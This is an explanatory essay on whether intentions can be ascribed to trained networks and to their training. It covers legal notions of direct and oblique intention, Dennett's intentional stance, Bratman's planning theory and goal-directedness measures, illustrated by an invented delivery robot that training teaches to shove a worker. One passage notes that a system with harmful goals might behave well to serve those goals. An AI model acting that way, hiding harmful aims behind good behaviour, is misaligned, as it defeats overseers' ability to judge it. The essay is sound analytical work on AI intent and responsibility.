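# Ascribing intentions to trained networks and to the training that shaped them

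## The question, its terms and a worked example

To ascribe an intention to someone is to claim that they acted in order to bring something about. People do this all the time, and most carefully after something has gone wrong. One driver might run a man over on purpose, a second might see that the car will hit him and keep going, and a third might never notice him. The injuries may be identical, but hardly anyone would say the drivers did the same thing.

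The same question now arises about trained neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the behaviour scores well. If a network steers a machine into a person, an investigator may want to know whether the network intended the harm, foresaw it, or did neither. The network may contain nothing that looks like a plan. The harmful behaviour may also exist only because training made it useful, and then any intention could lie with the training process or the people who ran it.

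### Direct and oblique intention

Much of the vocabulary comes from criminal law, where the difference between intending a death and risking one can separate murder from manslaughter. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation summary from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, ranks intention as the most blameworthy state of mind, recklessness next and negligence last. A reckless person unreasonably takes a risk they know about, while a negligent person takes less care than a reasonable person would.

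Direct intention is acting in order to bring an outcome about, as an end or as a means. The Law Commission recommended much the same wording in 2006, according to its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), but no statute yet defines intention for murder. A person can intend an outcome without enjoying it, as a dental patient intends an extraction, an example cited by Ashton (2021) in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. A person can also intend an unlikely outcome. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, and who hits, still intended to hit. Ashton also counts as intended the intermediate results that a person needs to reach a goal. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, regardless of his ultimate aim.

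A person obliquely intends an outcome when they act foreseeing it as a virtually certain side effect, without aiming at it. The standard illustration, which Ashton quotes from the Law Commission, is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not act in order to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, trace the example to a 1987 article on oblique intention by Williams. The bomber directly intends the explosion because it is a means to the payout. The deaths gain him nothing, since the insurers would still owe him for the plane if every passenger somehow survived.

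Mountford Chambers regard this man as no less blameworthy than one who set out to kill. English courts have been more cautious. A jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it, but it need not, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled that a judge had been wrong to tell jurors that they must. For accomplices, the Law Commission explains, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that foresight is evidence of intention but not the same thing. The legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth complained that nobody had said when jurors should decline to find intention in a case of virtual certainty. Tadros, in the Law Commission's account, would have defined intention narrowly and listed separately the other states of mind that suffice for murder. That approach suits machines better because it separates what a system aims at from what it predicts. English law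 may still change. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) page gives 30 September 2026 as the consultation's closing date and 2028 as the expected year of the final report.

Virtual certainty needs one refinement. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The deaths are then very unlikely, but it would be odd if the owner didn't count as intending them just because the bomb was badly made. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold C, given either the act alone or the act and the success of the aim. The probability of the deaths given the act alone is only 0.015. But the insurers pay only if the plane explodes, and an explosion kills everyone aboard, so the probability of the deaths given a payout is 0.015/0.015 = 1.

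The definition also includes trivial results. Ashton's bomber could have gone shopping instead, so by this definition he obliquely intended not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange. This matters little, because not going shopping needs no excuse. A more serious exception, which Ashton takes from the lawyer J. C. Smith, is the case of a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause bad injuries but that the fire would kill the child. Smith would not say that someone obliquely intends a result when the purpose of the act is to avoid it.

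The foresight has to be the actor's own, and a sensible bystander's prediction is at best a clue to it. The trial judge in Moloney reminded jurors that they could not look inside a man's head to see his intent and had to infer it from what he said and did. Ashton points out that investigators can look inside an algorithm. But they may find no predictions to examine, because some algorithms play games at a superhuman level without explicitly predicting the results of their actions.

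### Terminal, instrumental and incidental harm

Another set of labels classifies the harms themselves. Terminal harm is the goal, instrumental harm is a means to a goal, and incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing one. In the original story of the plane, a passenger's death is incidental. If the owner instead hates a passenger and plants the bomb to kill him, the death is terminal. If the owner has insured the passenger's life and not the plane, the death is instrumental, since the owner gets paid only if the passenger dies. Anyone who does terminal or instrumental harm directly intends it. Incidental harm ranges from side effects that the agent foresaw as virtually certain, through reckless and negligent ones, to pure accidents.

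Each of these definitions refers to a goal, and a goal has to belong to somebody. If lightning had brought the plane down, the passengers would also have died, but it would make no sense to ask whether their deaths were the lightning's end, its means or its side effect. The labels also depend on whose goal is meant. Suppose the owner pays a helper to plant the bomb, and the helper agrees because he wants one of the passengers dead. That passenger's death is terminal relative to the helper and incidental relative to the owner, and there is no further fact about which it really was.

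### A delivery robot

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A network steers a delivery robot. The robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and loses 0.05 for each step, so a delivery in n steps gives a total, or return, of 1 − 0.05n. A worker standing on a sensor keeps a door on the short route shut. The robot can shove the worker off the sensor, take the long route, or try the short route without shoving the worker, in which case it fails after 20 steps. If the robot drives at full speed after going through the door, it knocks a crate onto a second worker. Slowing down prevents this but adds two steps.

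| What the robot does | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, if someone holds the door open | 8 | 0.60 |
| Short route, shoving the worker at the door | 10 | 0.50 |
| Short route, shoving, then slowing down for the crate | 12 | 0.40 |
| Long route | 16 | 0.20 |
| Short route without a shove, door shut | 20, no delivery | −1.00 |

The reward in the example contains no term for injury and no penalty for shoving or for the falling crate. A penalty of more than 0.30 for shoving would have made the long route the better choice, and a penalty of more than 0.10 for the falling crate would have made it worth slowing down.

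The network's *policy* is the rule by which it turns what it observes into what it does. For an observation s, the policy gives each available action a a probability π(a | s), and the parameters, written θ, fix those probabilities. At the start of training they are more or less arbitrary. The robot runs through an episode, a program adds up the rewards, and the program then changes the parameters slightly. In the simplest form of reward-based training, the policy-gradient method, the change is

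Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the return of the episode, b is a baseline (usually the average return so far), and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The sum runs over the steps t of the episode, and each term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action the robot took at that step more probable. The update therefore makes everything the robot did in the episode more probable if the episode went better than average, and less probable if it went worse.

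If we ignore the crate for now, an untrained network that is equally likely to shove, go round, or try the shut door without a shove has an average return of (0.50 + 0.20 − 1.00)/3 = −0.10. Shoving beats that average by 0.60 and the long route beats it by 0.30, while the shut door falls short by 0.90. At first, training makes both shoving and the long route more common. As the network tries the shut door less often, its average return rises. Once the average passes 0.20, the long route is worse than average and becomes less common. If training goes on long enough, the network almost always shoves.

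The return R is not an input to the network here. It only scales the change that the program makes after the episode, so a network can learn to shove reliably without ever representing that shoving raises the return. Many methods add a second network that learns to predict returns, and some add a *world model*, an internal representation that a system can use to work out the consequences of its actions, but the simple method requires neither. The formula also doesn't identify which action produced the return. If an episode's return is above average, the update makes the robot's speed past the crate more probable along with the shove. When training stops, the result is a *frozen network*, whose parameters no longer change, though it can still respond to new inputs.

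If a person steered the robot by remote control for the same rewards, few people would find the case puzzling. Suppose she shoves the worker to get the door open. She directly intends the shove because it is her means of opening the door, and the harm is instrumental if we count the shove itself as the harm, regardless of any bruises. The falling crate does not help her. If she knows it will almost certainly fall, she obliquely intends the fall, and if she does not, she is reckless, careless or unlucky. The network produces the same movements and the same return, but we cannot tell from the movements whether it has anything that plays the role of her purpose or her knowledge about the crate.

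Two versions of the network illustrate the difficulty. Network A shoves whenever its camera shows a worker at the door. Network B shoves only if the door is also shut. In every training episode with a worker at the door, the worker was on the sensor and the door was shut, so A and B behaved identically in training and earned the same returns. They would behave differently if somebody held the door open while a worker stood there. Network B would drive through in 8 steps and earn 0.60. Network A would first spend two steps shoving the worker unnecessarily, so it would finish in 10 steps and earn 0.50. This difference does not settle whether B shoves in order to open the door while A merely reacts to workers, because B's rule adds only one condition to A's, and a thermostat also follows a conditional rule.

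### Who could have had the intention

The *bearer* of an intention is the system to which someone ascribes it. The obvious candidate is the network, which controlled the robot when it shoved the worker. Another is the network together with its training process, which made shoving common because of the returns it brought, somewhat as natural selection shapes an animal's reflexes. The people who trained the network are also candidates, since they chose the reward and left injury out of it.

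Lawyers already treat the owner of an algorithm separately from the algorithm. As Ashton explains, an algorithm is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, and an owner who uses one to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. The case is harder when the algorithm learned the harmful behaviour without instructions from anybody, which the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch call a hard AI crime. No one may then be criminally responsible for the harm. Prosecutors cannot easily treat the owner as an accomplice either, because an accomplice's guilt depends on someone else having committed the crime, and the algorithm has committed none. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intention for algorithms would make it harder for an owner to plead ignorance of what the algorithm was trying to do, but does not claim that an intention in the algorithm amounts to one in its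 owner.

The analysis of the robot begins with three questions about the network alone: whether ascribing a purpose to it predicts what it does, whether it has the commitments that the planning theory of intention requires, and what researchers have found when they looked for plans inside real networks. It then covers whether to treat the network or its training as the agent, a causal test of which outcomes the system acts for, whether selection by training counts as intending, and what a history of rewards reveals about a network's aims. The last two topics are who foresaw the falling crate and how to label the harms.

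## Testing whether a purpose predicts what the network does

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the robot really does want to deliver the parcel quickly if assuming so lets us predict what it will do at a door it has never encountered, and if we could not predict as much from a simpler assumption. On his view, it has this want whether or not anyone ever finds a plan among its parameters.

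### The physical, design and intentional stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we predict what the system will do by applying the laws of physics to its physical makeup. This works for any system in principle, but it is rarely practical for complicated ones. From the design stance, we assume that the system has a certain design and will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it would do if filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. Dennett also applies the design stance to hearts and kidneys, which he regards as designed by evolution.

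When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants given what it believes. Under Dennett's rules, we ascribe to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, while a false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. We also ascribe some basic desires, and then a desire for whatever the system believes to be the best means to its other ends. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as the evidence requires. The predictions are often coarse. For example, a chess player can rarely predict the opponent's exact next move, but can narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones.

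Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. This test excludes objects such as the lectern in his lecture room, which is his own example. We could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. But the description gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the belief and the desire to fit.

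A description can therefore be worth using because it saves effort. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Anyone can transmit such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes with a few errors, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Dennett then imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. An observer could predict White's next move by calculating the future of trillions of cells, or by finding White's best move and assuming the computer will play it. The calculation would never be wrong, but the chess prediction sometimes would be, because the program may play badly. Dennett accepts this risk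 because the more reliable predictions usually take far too much effort to make, even though physical predictions override design predictions, which override intentional ones.

Whether the intentional stance works is an objective matter, even though we can choose whether to take it. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation would not need the stance, which might seem to make intentions depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies that these Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he dials in an order, but would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

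### The two networks again

Dennett's account suggests a test for trained networks. Before seeing how a network behaves in new conditions, an investigator writes down a profile, meaning a set of desires and beliefs. The investigator then derives predictions from that profile, from a rival profile, and from the shortest rule that fits the training record. The rule serves as the design-stance account, though nobody wrote it and the investigator has to guess it. Finally, the investigator runs the network in those conditions and compares how accurate each set of predictions was and how long a description it required.

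The new conditions are essential because every candidate fits the training record. Networks A and B are alike except that B shoves a worker only when the door is shut. On one profile, either network wants a quick delivery and believes that the door will open once nobody is standing on the sensor. On a rival profile, it wants no workers near the door. Suppose that both networks have also met doors with a visible bar across them, though never with a worker present, and have learned to take the long route. They could then have learned from experience to believe that barred doors stay shut.

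| Condition | Wants a quick delivery | Wants no workers near the door | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on the sensor, door shut (training) | Shoves | Shoves | Shoves | Shoves |
| Worker at the door, somebody holding it open | Drives through | Shoves | Shoves | Drives through |
| Worker on the sensor, door barred | Takes the long route | Shoves | Shoves | Shoves |
| Box on the sensor, door shut | Pushes the box off | Does not push | Does not push | Does not push |

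A desire for quick delivery predicts network A's behavior poorly. A desire to have no workers near the door predicts it perfectly, but so does the equally short rule "shove if there is a worker". The second desire restates the rule, much as the lectern's desire restates the fact that lecterns don't move.

Network B does better at the open door, where it drives through as the delivery profile predicts. But it also shoves the worker at a barred door, where this achieves nothing, and ignores a box that it could push off the sensor. Both results count against the idea that B shoves in order to open the door. A rule with two conditions predicts what B does in all four rows, so the purpose adds nothing in B's case either. The purpose would add something for a network that matched the delivery profile in every row, because each new row would add a clause to that network's rule while the purpose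 stayed the same length.

We have to judge how far the new conditions should differ from training. *Grokking the intentional stance*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that we can require a profile to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but that building such a profile takes further assumptions about how the system works. In the third row, we already assume that the network can recognise a bar with a worker in front of it. If it can't, its failure there reflects poor vision and is weak evidence about its purpose.

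### Turning the stance into a number

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made an early attempt to automate the comparison. They call a system a device if we describe it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. They give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions:

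P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the actions averaged over a list of possible goals and over how often the agent makes mistakes. M(device) is the same average over possible reaction rules. A family of descriptions that could fit almost any actions spreads its probability over many possibilities, so fitting the actions that occurred counts less in its favor.

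The test system was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, and an agent could want only one balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
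| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 for the direct route means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route is also classified as an agent's, so a system can pursue a goal badly and still count as an agent. But the result depends on which descriptions the experimenter allows. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device explanation scored 64.49 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.14. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, the agent's score fell to 30.30, changing the classification from device to agent.

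The verdict also doesn't show that a system plans. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network picks moves without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its parameters. The formula must also give networks A and B identical probabilities in training, because they produce identical records there.

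MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a question of degree: how much better can we predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal? They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision among n options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

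where π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · U(a, s)). Here U(a, s) is the utility to expect from action a in situation s, and the average runs over what the system really does. The number β sets how sharply the imagined agent prefers better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best one. The algorithm computes the imagined agent's behaviour for some β, compares its expected utility with the real system's, and adjusts β until the two match. It then reports how much better this agent predicts the real choices than random guessing does. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

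The measure gives networks A and B the same score on the robot's training decision, but different scores when somebody holds the door open. If we leave out slowing down, the training decision has three options: shoving, the long route and the shut door. Shoving is the best option and both networks always shove, so both get the maximum score for three options, log 3 or about 1.10. When somebody holds the door open, the options are driving through (0.60), shoving first (0.50) and the long route (0.20). Network B still scores 1.10. Network A always takes the second-best option, and even the best choice of β gives that option a probability of only 0.36, barely above one in three, so its score drops to 0.09.

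Those figures use the training reward as the goal. MEG can also search over many utility functions and report the highest score. Network A then scores 1.10 again, because a utility function that values only moving the worker predicts its shove in both conditions. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the risk that some odd utility function will fit any policy. To guard against this, they exclude the system's own actions from the utility function and let it refer only to other variables, such as where things end up. This does not help with A, because the utility function can still refer to the worker's position.

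In their experiments on a small grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as they made a policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They list other limits. The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, and a low score may only mean that the investigator left out the variable that mattered. The score also depends on the situations the system happens to meet, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them to different places. Finally, a policy that reliably brings about the worst outcome scores as high as one that reliably brings about the best, unless the investigator adds a minus sign. An investigator using MEG to test whether a robot aims at injuries would need that sign to distinguish causing injuries from preventing them.

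### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar comparison on a real network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a full grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, they made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They counted how many of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal.

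The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. The model may have been worse at finding the way in a maze, rather than wanting the goal less. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these two explanations by measuring a model's abilities on subtasks and then how fully it uses them on the whole task. Arghal and colleagues instead altered the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating and transposing them and by swapping start and goal. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures, which is what the goal profile predicts and counts against a rule such as "prefer to go right".

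Their tests with a key most closely resemble the example of the robot's door. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. If the model's only purpose was to reach the goal, it would ignore the useless key, and if its purpose was to collect keys, it would take the key every time. It took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs.

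The goal profile predicts these results much better than a desire for keys does, but the exceptions are too regular to dismiss as noise. The model usually behaved like network B at the open door, but occasionally like network A. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association, but they didn't test that explanation.

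To look for the beliefs that the profile ascribes, the researchers also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time, locating the model and the goal roughly and the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered. This suggests that many mistakes came from a bad map rather than from a lack of interest in the goal, and it gives the false beliefs the kind of explanation that Dennett requires. But in most conditions the real grid predicted the moves slightly better than the recovered map did. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, though a prediction that allows more possibilities is more likely to be right anyway.

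The researchers used a second probe to predict upcoming moves. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing, against 25% for guessing, but it got the first five all right in only 7.3% of cases at best. Probe accuracy does not establish that the model used the information. Altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change the moves, and the researchers had to alter all the layers at once to have an effect. The behavioural evidence for the goal profile is therefore firmer than the evidence about beliefs, but it comes from one fairly small model on one kind of task.

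### Objections

Critics often complain that the intentional stance lets us ascribe beliefs and desires even to thermostats. A thermostat turns the boiler off when the room is warm enough, and we can predict this by supposing that it wants a certain temperature and believes that the room has reached it. Dennett accepts this, and thinks that thermostats and people differ only in degree, though enormously. A simple thermostat would work just as well controlling the water level in a tank, so little about it makes its "belief" a belief about heat. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and we could ascribe more specific beliefs and desires to it.

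*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test. We may describe a system as thinking or wanting only if doing so connects episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails because one mechanism already connects everything it does, and networks A and B fail for the same reason. A robot that shoves a worker, pushes off a box and goes round a barred door would pass, because these actions are connected by their shared purpose of getting the parcel delivered. This test seems better for assigning blame. A theory of belief can include thermostats with little harm, but an investigator who concludes that a robot intended an injury should mean more than that some mechanism in it was triggered.

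The more serious difficulty is that different aims can fit the same record of behaviour. Testing under more conditions can rule some out, just as a longer coded message leaves fewer ways to decipher it, but Dennett denies that this must always leave only one. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, whose accounts of a woman named Ella predict her behaviour about equally well over the years. Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's does not. If she does, Jones can count his failure to predict it as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which account was right.

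This complicates an investigation, which usually concerns one event. A profile can predict thousands of deliveries well and still leave open whether this particular shove fit the pattern or was noise. Behaviour can also reveal only so much about goals, even in principle. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and others that an observer can infer an agent's goals only within bounds, which depend on how far the agent's model of the world differs from the real world. They add that a system with harmful goals might behave well because doing so serves those goals. In that case the record would support the wrong profile until conditions changed.

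A further problem with language models is that an intentional profile might predict the character a model plays very well without describing anything that the network wants. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. The network learned to continue text of every kind, and a prompt that describes a helpful assistant leads it to produce what such an assistant would write. A different prompt can bring out a character with opposite aims. When a chatbot claims to have thought of an object for a guessing game, regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

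A defender of Dennett can reply that the intentional stance was only ever meant to predict behavior. If a model can send emails or move a robot, a character's aims predict what will happen to other people just as well as a real agent's aims would. That is good enough for someone deciding whether to switch the system off, but less satisfactory for someone deciding what had the intention, because the aims may belong to the network together with its prompt. The investigator can test this with the same procedure, keeping the task fixed and changing the character's name, manner and instructions. An aim that persists through these changes is a better candidate for the network's own than one that disappears with the prompt.

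### Means and side effects

The intentional stance handles means well. Under Dennett's rules, we ascribe to a system a desire for whatever it believes is the best means to its ends, so a robot that fits the delivery profile also wants the worker off the sensor. It directly intends the shove, and the harm is instrumental. We can test whether the shove is only a means by looking at conditions where it would be useless, such as when the door is open. If it is only a means, the robot should stop shoving.

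Without such conditions, a measure like MEG cannot distinguish a means from an end. Suppose the long route is closed and the robot can only shove the worker or wait, so its choice affects the delivery only through whether the worker leaves the sensor. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such a case the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the final result. The robot would look at least as intent on moving the worker as on delivering the parcel, and the score would not show whether the harm was instrumental or terminal.

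A utility function that values only a side effect can score just as well. In training, the crate falls on the second worker whenever the robot shoves through the door at full speed, and never otherwise. A function that values only the falling crate therefore predicts the robot's choice among the three options perfectly and also scores 1.10. To separate the two aims, we could move the crate so that it falls only if the robot makes a two-step detour. A robot that wants a quick delivery would leave the crate alone and finish in 10 steps for a return of 0.50, while one that wants the crate to fall would take 12 steps for a return of 0.40.

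If the robot leaves the crate alone, the fall was not its aim in training, but the robot might still have foreseen it. The stance gives little help in deciding whether it did, because under Dennett's rule we ascribe only beliefs in truths that are relevant to the system's interests. Nothing in the reward depends on the crate, so the delivery profile predicts the same behaviour whether or not it includes a belief that the crate will fall. The belief would change the prediction only if the fall hindered the robot, for instance by blocking its path. If the robot slowed down the first time it met such a layout, that would be some evidence that it could predict the fall.

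## What the planning theory requires of an intention

The *planning theory* of intention, which the philosopher Michael Bratman sets out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), requires more than the intentional stance, which allows us to ascribe an intention without finding any particular state inside the system. Bratman treats an intention as a commitment. Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, and from then on reasons and acts differently from someone who merely wants to.

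### Intentions as commitments

Many philosophers have tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. On their view, someone who raises an arm with the intention of stopping a taxi wants a taxi, believes that raising an arm will get one, and raises it because of both. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, objects that this approach neglects intentions about the future. People form these partly because thinking takes time and it helps to do some of it in advance, and partly because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. Desires are little help here because they leave matters open. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that it isn't irrational for him to want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but that it would be a mistake to intend both.

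Bratman illustrates the roles of an intention with his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan poses a problem about means, since he has to get from his hotel to the airport. Together with his other plans, it also rules out some options. He is meeting an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and compares only the cab and the bus for speed, convenience and cost. Finally, the plan guides what he does. If he has decided to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally try to take one. In lecture slides on the theory, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) add that people track whether they have succeeded and tend to try again if they haven't.

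None of this would work if he reconsidered his plan every few minutes, so an intention also has to resist reconsideration. He must reconsider if he comes to believe he can't do what he planned, but many smaller surprises give him no reason to.

An intention also differs from a prediction. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while doubting that he will, because he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. Philosophers such as Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman disagree, and hold that anyone who intends to do something must believe that they will do it. Bratman has the weaker requirement that a person's intentions be strongly consistent, meaning that it should be possible to carry them all out together if the person's beliefs are true.

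### The two bombers

Bratman uses two wartime pilots to distinguish means from side effects, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children and terrify the population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about their deaths and decided that destroying the plant matters more. Both men know that the children will die, but Bratman holds that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

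Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is open and which bombs would destroy it. Strategic Bomber needs to know such things only about the plant. Suppose that moving some troops would help both missions but would also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject the idea because it conflicts with his plan, while Strategic Bomber can welcome it. If the first bombs miss the school, Terror Bomber tries again. Strategic Bomber flies home once the plant is in ruins, even if the school is still standing.

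Keeping track of an outcome isn't enough to show that someone intends it. Bratman describes a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. He normally pays no attention to their condition, which is a sign that he doesn't intend to wear them down. But even if he used the wear to estimate how far he had run, he still wouldn't intend it. Strategic Bomber could likewise watch the school to help him find the plant. So an investigator who finds that a robot's camera followed the crate as it fell hasn't shown that the robot intended the fall.

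The woman who steers the delivery robot by remote control resembles Terror Bomber at the door, because she pushes from another angle if her first shove fails. She resembles Strategic Bomber at the crate, because she drives on if it doesn't move.

Many people think the difference between the bombers matters morally. According to the principle of double effect, knowingly causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end may be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Bratman sets this principle aside because he is mainly interested in the psychology. We can likewise ask whether a robot caused a harm as a means without first deciding whether that makes it worse.

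### Choice with commitment

The theory does not exclude machines. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used it to design part of an artificial agent with limited time and computing power. A major function of the agent's plans was to reduce the further reasoning it had to do.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned the theory into a formal logic. They analyse an intention as a goal together with conditions under which the agent may drop it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe the strictest case as fanatical commitment. Writing B(p) for "the agent believes p", we can put the rule like this:

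keep the goal p until B(p has been achieved) or B(p cannot be achieved)

A less fanatical agent ties its goal to a reason and may also drop the goal when that reason no longer holds. Suppose the robot intends to get the worker off the sensor because it wants the door open. It should stop shoving once it believes that the worker is off the sensor, that it cannot move the worker, or that someone else has opened the door.

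Cohen and Levesque also wanted their agents to be able to foresee side effects without intending all of them. The rule for dropping goals helps with this. Suppose the robot expects the crate to fall when it drives past, and then learns that the crate will fall only with an extra push. The fall hasn't happened and is still possible, so a robot committed to it would give the push, while one that merely expected it would change its prediction and drive on.

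*Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* credits Cohen and Levesque with capturing part of Bratman's theory but denies that they solved all the side-effect problems. One difficulty with the rule arises when an agent could never come to doubt that a side effect would follow. The agent would then expect the side effect for as long as it had the goal, so we could not distinguish the expectation from the goal by seeing which it dropped first.

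### Acting intentionally without intending the act

According to Bratman, a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that. In his example, he plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he has to guide a missile to a target. He knows that he can't hit both targets, because the machines shut down if he is about to. He tries for both anyway, since this improves his chances of hitting one.

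Suppose he hits target 1, through skill and in the way he was trying to. Bratman thinks he hits it intentionally. If this required an intention to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying equally hard for both. But he knew he could not hit both, so the two intentions would have been inconsistent and he would have been irrational to have them. Since his strategy is sensible, Bratman concludes that he had neither intention. He may have intended only to try for each target, or to hit one of the two.

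A critic could reply that the only thing the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman answers that the player adjusted each missile by watching its own target, rather than firing vaguely at the pair, and that he stopped trying for target 1 because he saw that he had hit it.

The distinction between doing something intentionally and intending to do it applies to other cases too. Suppose the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and he notices during the race that he is wearing them down. Bratman thinks he wears them down intentionally, though he still doesn't intend to. By the same reasoning, Strategic Bomber may kill the children intentionally without intending to. We call such acts intentional partly because we hold people responsible for them. For Bratman, our interest in responsibility can affect which acts count as intentional, but not which intentions we ascribe,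 because intentions have to explain how a person reasons and behaves.

Skill works in a similar way. A basketball player taking a jump shot has to stop on his left foot. He may do this intentionally, but a practised player only needs to intend the shot. Skill also affects whether we call a success intentional. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* describes a first-time darts player who hits the bullseye and then misses twice. The player intended to hit it, but we may put the hit down to luck. A trained network is skilled enough that it rarely needs luck, but skill alone doesn't show that it intended anything.

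Bratman still requires the agent to have intended something, such as taking the shot or running the race, so this gives us no clear way to say that a network without plans shoved the worker intentionally. He considers one possible exception. If somebody unexpectedly throws him a ball, he catches it intentionally, unlike blinking as it approaches, but he may not have intended to do anything. He wonders whether a general intention to protect himself from flying objects could explain the catch, but leaves the question open.

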